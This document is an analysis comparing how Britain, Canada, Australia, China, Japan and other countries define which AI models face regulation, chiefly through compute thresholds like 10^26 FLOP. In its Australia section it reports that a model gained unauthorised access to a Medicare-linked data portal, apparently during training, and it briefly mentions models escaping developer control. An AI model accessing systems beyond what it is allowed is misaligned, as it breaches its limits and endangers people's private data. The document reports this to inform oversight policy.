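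*Guardrails for growth*, from the Commons committee that covers business and science, identifies ten gaps in this approach. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms and "risk thresholds". A risk threshold limits how much danger the government will accept from a model, while a compute threshold determines which models are examined more closely. The committee wants to start with the risk threshold, which South Korea seems to have left open.

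Several of the other gaps concern what happens before release. The government has no legal power to access models, and developers do not have to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee also wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models. Any law on these points would have to cover developers before their models have customers, so a test based on use would not work. The government would probably have to return to compute, capability forecasts or the identity of the company.

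For now, ministers are giving priority to an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to set common standards before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Britain is therefore unlikely to adopt a compute threshold soon, unless other countries agree on one.

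Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, published a transcript of his exchange with Burnham in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In it, Burnham explains his urgency by quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. If the faster progress includes more efficient training, the 2024 plan for thresholds that ministers could change quickly would be more useful than a number written into an act.

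### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Most of the Act's duties applied to "high-impact" systems, and the bill left the criteria for these to regulations. The government could have included compute among the criteria, but the factors it published in March 2023 concerned use and harm, such as how severe the harm could be, how widely people used the system and whether they could opt out.

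In November 2023 Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed classes of high-impact use and added duties for general-purpose systems, defined as systems designed for many fields and purposes, including some not considered during development. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources examined the amendments to inform Australia's own plans in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). It reported that Canada assumed all general-purpose models were inherently high-risk, so any model that met the definition would have had to comply.

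The duties included taking measures on data, assessing foreseeable harm, describing the system in plain language, testing whether safeguards worked, and providing for human oversight. They resemble parts of the Korean safety duty but would have applied to far more developers.

Compute was never a criterion in AIDA. Training a language model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a sixteen-thousandth of the Korean threshold, and would cost about $8,400 on the assumptions used earlier. If a start-up designed such a model for many purposes and sold it, the Canadian duties would have applied. AIDA would therefore have covered capable models that fall just below a compute threshold, but also a great many weak ones.

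AIDA never became law because Bill C-27, which contained it, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. That June, Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

### Australia's guardrails of 2024

Australia's September 2024 proposals paper set out ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. They included risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and formal assessments of compliance.

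The department adapted the Canadian definition of general-purpose models. Its version would have covered any model that people could use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", either directly or as part of another system. This was wider than the Canadian wording because it depended on what people could do with a model, not on what the developer designed it for. The department called this a focus on what the technology can do. A model that did many things badly would still have met the definition, which depended on the range of a model's abilities and not on their strength.

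The department proposed to cover all general-purpose models because people can use them in unforeseen ways. But it also asked whether low-risk and high-risk models should have different guardrails, and supporters of a compute threshold could have suggested one in response.

The paper's account of foreign law does not show that the US and the EU both had compute tests. It describes President Biden's executive order as applying above "certain thresholds of capability", although the order's thresholds were numbers of training operations. For the EU, it lists a model's complexity, test results and number of users as measures of high-impact capabilities, but omits the 10^25 FLOP presumption.

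The draft definition of a developer was also broad. It included anyone who adapts or combines models, so a company that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples could have had a developer's duties. The department asked how much a company should be able to change a model before taking on those duties. The EU sets that limit with its one-third rule, and South Korea uses the undefined term "substantial modification".

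Later in 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, the committee wanted the list of these uses to include general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. This would have put two kinds of test in one list, because a general-purpose model is not really a use. The government did not enact the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk, assigns a new AI Safety Institute to test AI and advise those regulators.

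### Australia's frontier AI law

The Australian government changed course in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards that a new Office of AI would draft. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* describes rules on data centres' energy use and on payment for creative work, with a bill due in early 2027. The Prime Minister's later statement, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, also refers to national laws by early 2027.

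Attention then turned to the companies that train the models, after OpenAI reported in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. A parliamentary committee on AI sent the prime minister its early advice in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts stationed inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

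On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of companies' safety frameworks.

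The standards are meant for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, but the announcement did not define the term. ZDNet Korea reported on 14 November that the government would decide the detailed criteria and the timetable later. Australia has therefore neither adopted nor rejected the 10^26 figure.

The parliamentary committee's final report, later that month, also leaves the definition open. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supported the new regulator among more than 40 recommendations. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, it also wanted conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. Those conditions would require a definition of "advanced", and a compute figure would suit them well because very large training runs are hard to hide.

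There is a good practical case for using the American definition in the main law too, because companies that sell frontier models in California already have to know whether they have passed 10^26 operations and would not have to count again. In 2024 the department wanted Australia to align with other countries because most highly capable models came from abroad.

If Australia adopts a threshold of 10^26 operations, it would need to include developers that intend to use that much compute, as California does, or its rules might not apply to the kind of incident that prompted them, the Medicare breach. OpenAI's strategy chief told the committee that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not, which suggests that the model was still in training when it reached the portal. If a law counts only the operations completed so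 far, a model that will eventually use 1.5 × 10^26 is below the threshold for the first two thirds of its training.

Albanese's emphasis on companies could help here, because a law that covered a company on the basis of its largest model could also cover its smaller and unfinished ones, including small models distilled from large ones. The government would still need a way to identify the companies. A revenue test would be easy to apply but would miss a well-funded new laboratory with no sales. The regulator could instead draw up a list that included the laboratory, but the company would find it harder to predict when the law would apply.

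### How the alternatives compare

The table checks five hypothetical AIs against the tests that these governments proposed or now use. It applies each test separately, although the Canadian and Australian plans combined rules for general-purpose models with rules for particular uses.

| AI and training compute | Compute and capability (UK, 2024) | Any general-purpose model (Canada, 2023; Australia, 2024) | Type of use (all three countries) | Frontier company (Australia, 2026) |
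|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Only in a regulated use | Yes |
| Efficient chatbot with dangerous abilities, 5 × 10^25 | Depends on how the factors combine | Yes | Only in a regulated use | If its developer qualifies |
| Small chatbot, 6 × 10^21 | No | Yes | Only in a regulated use | Only if its developer qualifies through other models |
| Model that designs viruses, 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably not, because it is specialised | No | Possibly | If its developer qualifies |
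| Loan-screening program trained on a laptop | No | No | Yes | Only if its developer qualifies through other models |

Type of use is the best test for the loan-screening program, whose harm comes from the decisions people make with it. The test works badly for the efficient chatbot, because a criminal who uses the chatbot to plan an attack will not register that as a high-risk use, and the developer may have released it for purposes that no regulator covers.

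A capability test would address the efficient chatbot most directly, but it can't be run until the model exists. The result also depends on the testers' effort, since a model that seems harmless in a quick test may do much more with better tools or instructions. Britain's idea of using compute for an early forecast and benchmarks for a closer assessment was therefore sensible, but it needed a way to cover models that score high despite low training compute.

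None of the three countries relied on ministers to designate individual models. Canada's original bill came closest, since it would have let the government set the criteria by regulation, but that power applied only to categories of system. The EU can designate individual models, and the bill filed in Seoul in August 2026 would let South Korea do the same.

The virus-design model is the hardest case for these countries because it has only one purpose, which excludes it from the Canadian and Australian definitions of general-purpose AI, and its users are scientists doing ordinary research. Australia's 2024 principles for high-risk settings included risks to health and safety, so they might have covered the model, but only if someone assessed those risks before an accident or attack. In South Korea, the developer would at least have to consider the risk condition.

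## Compute tests considered in China, Japan and other countries in Asia and Latin America

China's draft export controls of October 2026 use the same figure as South Korea's safety duty, 10^26 floating-point operations. They would restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad but would not require developers to assess or reduce a model's risks. In 2024, Chinese scholars proposed safety duties based partly on compute, but they did not specify a threshold, and China has not enacted the duties. Japan's ruling party proposed duties for developers of large models, but the government then passed a law without them.

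### The Chinese scholars' draft

In March 2024 seven experts, most of them law professors, published a complete draft of a Chinese AI law as a suggestion to the government, not an official bill. The draft, available in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), sets stricter duties for a category called "critical AI".

Under Article 50, critical AI includes AI used in critical infrastructure and AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity. It also includes foundation models above "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The category combines high-impact and high-performance AI, which South Korea treats separately. A small medical program and a leading chatbot could both be critical AI, subject to the same duties.

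The draft gives no figure for compute and no rule for counting it. The unit is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the translation "compute" means computing power, a capacity usually measured in FLOP/s, such as that of the data centres the state plans and allocates. For a model, the word most naturally means the number of operations used in training, but officials writing the detailed rules could have chosen the size of the training cluster instead.

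It is also unclear whether a model has to reach all three levels. If it does, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that a company uses only for its own research would not be covered, because it has so few users. Developers also cannot know before training how many people will use a model, so requiring a certain scale of use would give up one of the main advantages of a compute test, that developers can apply it early.

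Under Article 61 of the draft, the government departments in charge of AI write the standards for grading it and adjust them as technology and uses change. The grades depend on how important the AI is to the economy and society, and on how much harm it could do. Under Article 62, the state then identifies critical AI and announces the results. A provider has seven working days after receiving notice to register on a national platform.

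Korean developers decide for themselves whether the safety duty applies, but under the Chinese draft a developer could not avoid the rules by concluding on its own that its model was too old or too safe. Officials would first have to find the model, however, and the articles on critical AI do not require developers to report their training compute. The departments could inspect a company's records, but they would need to know which companies to inspect.

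Under the Chinese draft, developers and providers of critical AI would need a specialised security team, a named person in charge and an emergency plan. They would also have to assess the AI's risks at least once a year, themselves or through an outside organisation. The Korean guideline requires developers to update their work on identifying risks more often, every quarter, but the Chinese draft adds random government inspections and, where necessary, outside audits.

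The scholars' draft competed with a model law from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of an early version of the model law. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the model law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as more flexible, with different tiers of regulation.

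Neither has become law. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the scholars' draft as proposed but not enacted. Geopolitechs quotes Zhang, the draft's lead author, as pointing out that the Chinese cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law but the 2025 plan did not. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reports on an updated academic proposal that focused on copyright, liability, and risks in medicine and finance.

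### China's rules for public services

Whether China's binding rules on generative AI apply depends mainly on who can use a service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, the government's April 2023 draft applied to any service that the public in mainland China could access, wherever the provider was. The final measures, in force since August 2023, still apply to services for the public but exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

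The rules therefore cover a chatbot trained with 6 × 10^21 FLOP if anyone in China can sign up for it, but not a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that its developer keeps in the laboratory. This makes sense for rules that are largely about what the public reads and sees, but less sense for risks such as a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen before the model has any users.

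The Future of Privacy Forum also raised cases where it was unclear how the draft would apply, such as a service licensed to one company for internal use and an open-source model that anyone can download. A compute test avoids these questions because the amount of compute used to train a model is the same whoever uses it.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of these concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment.

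Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Window*, lists the tests for large models. A company would need permission to export a model's core technology if the model meets any one of them:

- a computation total of at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- world-leading capability, meaning a place in the top ten.

A separate condition restricts the export of models trained on data that the state classes as "important". The draft prohibits the export of models trained on more sensitive "core" data. Neither condition depends on compute.

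The Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) mentions the parameter and capability tests but not the compute test, for which China proposed the same number as South Korea.

Rong's summary does not specify that only training operations count, although this is the natural reading. If the computation used to run a model counted too, a popular model could reach the threshold with little training. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it would reach 10^26 FLOP after processing 500 trillion tokens. Rong also gives no rule on fine-tuning, synthetic data or failed runs.

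The counting rule matters less in China than in South Korea. The Korean safety duty applies only to a model that meets all three conditions, but meeting any one of the Chinese tests is enough, so a model just below 10^26 FLOP can still be covered in China. For example, the efficient model described earlier, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, falls outside the Korean duty however capable it is, but the Chinese controls would restrict it if it ranked in the world's top ten.

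The parameter test probably brings more Chinese models under the controls than the compute test does. Rong reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only the parameters a model uses for each token count towards its training compute. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It would meet the parameter test with only 9% of the compute threshold.

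Parameters are easier to check than compute, since anyone with a copy of the model can count them, but they are a worse guide to capability. A developer can add parameters that contribute little, or build a stronger model by training a smaller one for longer. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained with 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, has only a quarter of the parameters the Chinese test requires.

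The capability test adjusts as models improve, because a model leaves the top ten when enough rivals overtake it. But Rong does not say which ranking to use, and different leaderboards put different models in the top ten. A company could also need permission for a transfer in March but not in April because an American competitor released a new model in between.

The draft measures clusters by the number of chips instead of operations. According to Rong, the controls concern clusters of at least 10,000 accelerator cards (the chips used to train and run AI) and techniques such as linking the chips and recovering from faults during training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 generation would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips a third as fast would need almost two and a half years, but the controls would still cover it.

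The tests for agents are more detailed. One covers planning technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the steps. Another covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90% of the time. The results would depend heavily on which jobs and tools the testers chose, since an agent that books flights reliably might fail at repairing software.

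### A trade control with safety reasons

The commerce ministry gives safety as one reason for the controls. In its published answers to reporters (2026), a spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ministry was particularly concerned about technology that writes malicious code, which attackers could use against infrastructure, defence or government systems. It also said the proposal followed international practice and was not aimed at any country.

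The ministry argued that technical thresholds give companies a clear boundary and keep the controls limited. It promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. This could eventually free an old model from the controls even though its training compute stays above 10^26 FLOP. South Korea's technology condition may have the same effect, but in China the model would stay restricted until the ministries changed the list.

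Rong gives a more commercial explanation. Manus, a company that built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong argues that the new list makes clear in advance which technologies the state regards as core national assets, and that it strengthens China's position in international AI negotiations.

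The details of the controls fit this explanation better than they fit a safety law. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They report who is receiving the technology, what it is for and roughly what it will cost. The ministry's description of the registration does not list test results or a risk assessment among the things companies must submit.

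Registration became compulsory on the day of the announcement, even for transfers that had begun but were not complete, so the 10^26 figure already has some legal effect.

Xinhua reports that a company can sell access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence, because the technology stays in China. The company does need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's computers. It can get an automatic licence in lower-risk cases, such as running the model on its own cloud servers abroad.

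A Chinese developer that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would need a Chinese licence to install it on the servers of a customer in Seoul, but not to sell that customer access over the internet. The Korean safety duty could apply in both cases if the model also met the technology and risk conditions.

The Chinese controls differ most clearly from a safety rule in how they treat open models. A safety regulator would want to examine a dangerous model before its developer published it for download, but the Chinese controls make publication easy. They exempt technology already in the public domain, and companies can get an automatic licence to release more as open source. The ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation. Rong expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to be largely unaffected, while ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, cannot use the exemption.

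### Japan's change of course

In February 2024 a project team in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party published an outline of a law on advanced AI. Under the outline, the government would have designated some developers of foundation models, partly based on the scale of their models. Those developers would have had to test their models for safety, including with outside experts, and report to the government on their compliance.

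"Scale" could have meant training compute, the number of parameters or the number of users. The choice would have mattered for a company that adapted a small open model for a very popular service, because it would have had many users but used very little compute. With designation, each company would at least have known whether it was covered, although a developer could not have been sure before training.

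Japan's government instead chose an AI promotion act, which became law in June 2025 and came fully into force that September. The act promotes AI research and use and lets the government investigate problems and give advice, but it contains no fines for companies. Businesses get practical guidance from non-binding guidelines, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), which the internal affairs and economy ministries updated in March 2026.

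The ministries say in the guidelines that they prefer voluntary measures because laws take time to write and can fall behind the technology, and because detailed duties could hold back innovation. They also cite Japan's hope that AI will help with labour shortages as its population ages.

These are reasonable objections to detailed rules for every AI business, but they are weaker against a high compute threshold, which would cover only the few companies that can pay for such a large training run. South Korea also tried to solve the problem of slow legislation by leaving the number to a decree.

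The guidelines define "advanced AI systems" as the most advanced systems, including cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI. The definition does not mention compute. It comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The definition is about as vague as South Korea's state-of-the-art condition, but vagueness does less harm in voluntary guidance because a company that misjudges whether its system qualifies faces no penalty.

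Companies can also report publicly on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, nine of them Japanese companies. The reports provide some information about safety work, but developers can choose not to submit one.

The guidelines mention computation as an environmental concern. The ministries suggest that businesses use lighter models, or choose a model to suit the task, when an AI system needs a lot of computation. This advice covers both building and running AI, and it would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models.

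The guidelines also define "learning" as the process of setting or improving a model's parameters with data, including pre-training and later training. If Japan adopted a compute threshold with that definition, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would count toward it. Generating synthetic data probably would not, because it changes no parameters. The Korean draft notice avoids this exclusion by expressly counting data preprocessing.

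### Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil

Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk. Taiwan's legislature passed an AI basic act the same month. The act consists mostly of principles and requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to develop a framework for classifying risks.

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version uses the term "systemic risk", as the EU does, but defines it by the harm that general-purpose and generative AI could do to fundamental rights. A Brazilian regulator applying that definition would have to judge a model's likely effects, whereas the EU can start with a presumption based on compute.

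### Three groups of countries

The table groups the Chinese and Japanese texts by how they treat compute.

| Treatment of compute | Text | Who settles the details | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the text | China's draft export controls, 10^26 | Commerce and science ministries | Draft, with registration already required |
| Named, but left to later rules | Chinese scholars' draft law | Government departments | Never enacted |
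| Absent | China's measures on public generative AI services | Not applicable | In force since 2023 |
| Absent | Japan's AI promotion act and guidelines | Not applicable | Act in force since 2025; guidelines voluntary |

The Japanese party outline falls between the last two groups because it mentioned scale but did not link it to compute. Among the countries discussed earlier, South Korea's decree sets a numerical compute threshold, Britain's 2024 proposal mentioned compute but gave no number, and Canada's bill did not mention it. Australia has not yet defined which companies its new law will cover.

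Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil are less clear cases. Their main categories are based on risks and effects, but each leaves part of the classification to later rules, in which officials could use compute as one sign of risk.

Of the texts in the table, only the export controls set a numerical threshold, and they also have the greatest need for a fixed one. An exporter has to know before signing a contract whether it needs a licence, and the commerce ministry cited that kind of clarity as a reason for its technical indicators. The scholars wanted standards that officials could adjust as AI changed, while the Japanese ministries doubted that binding rules could keep up with those changes at all.
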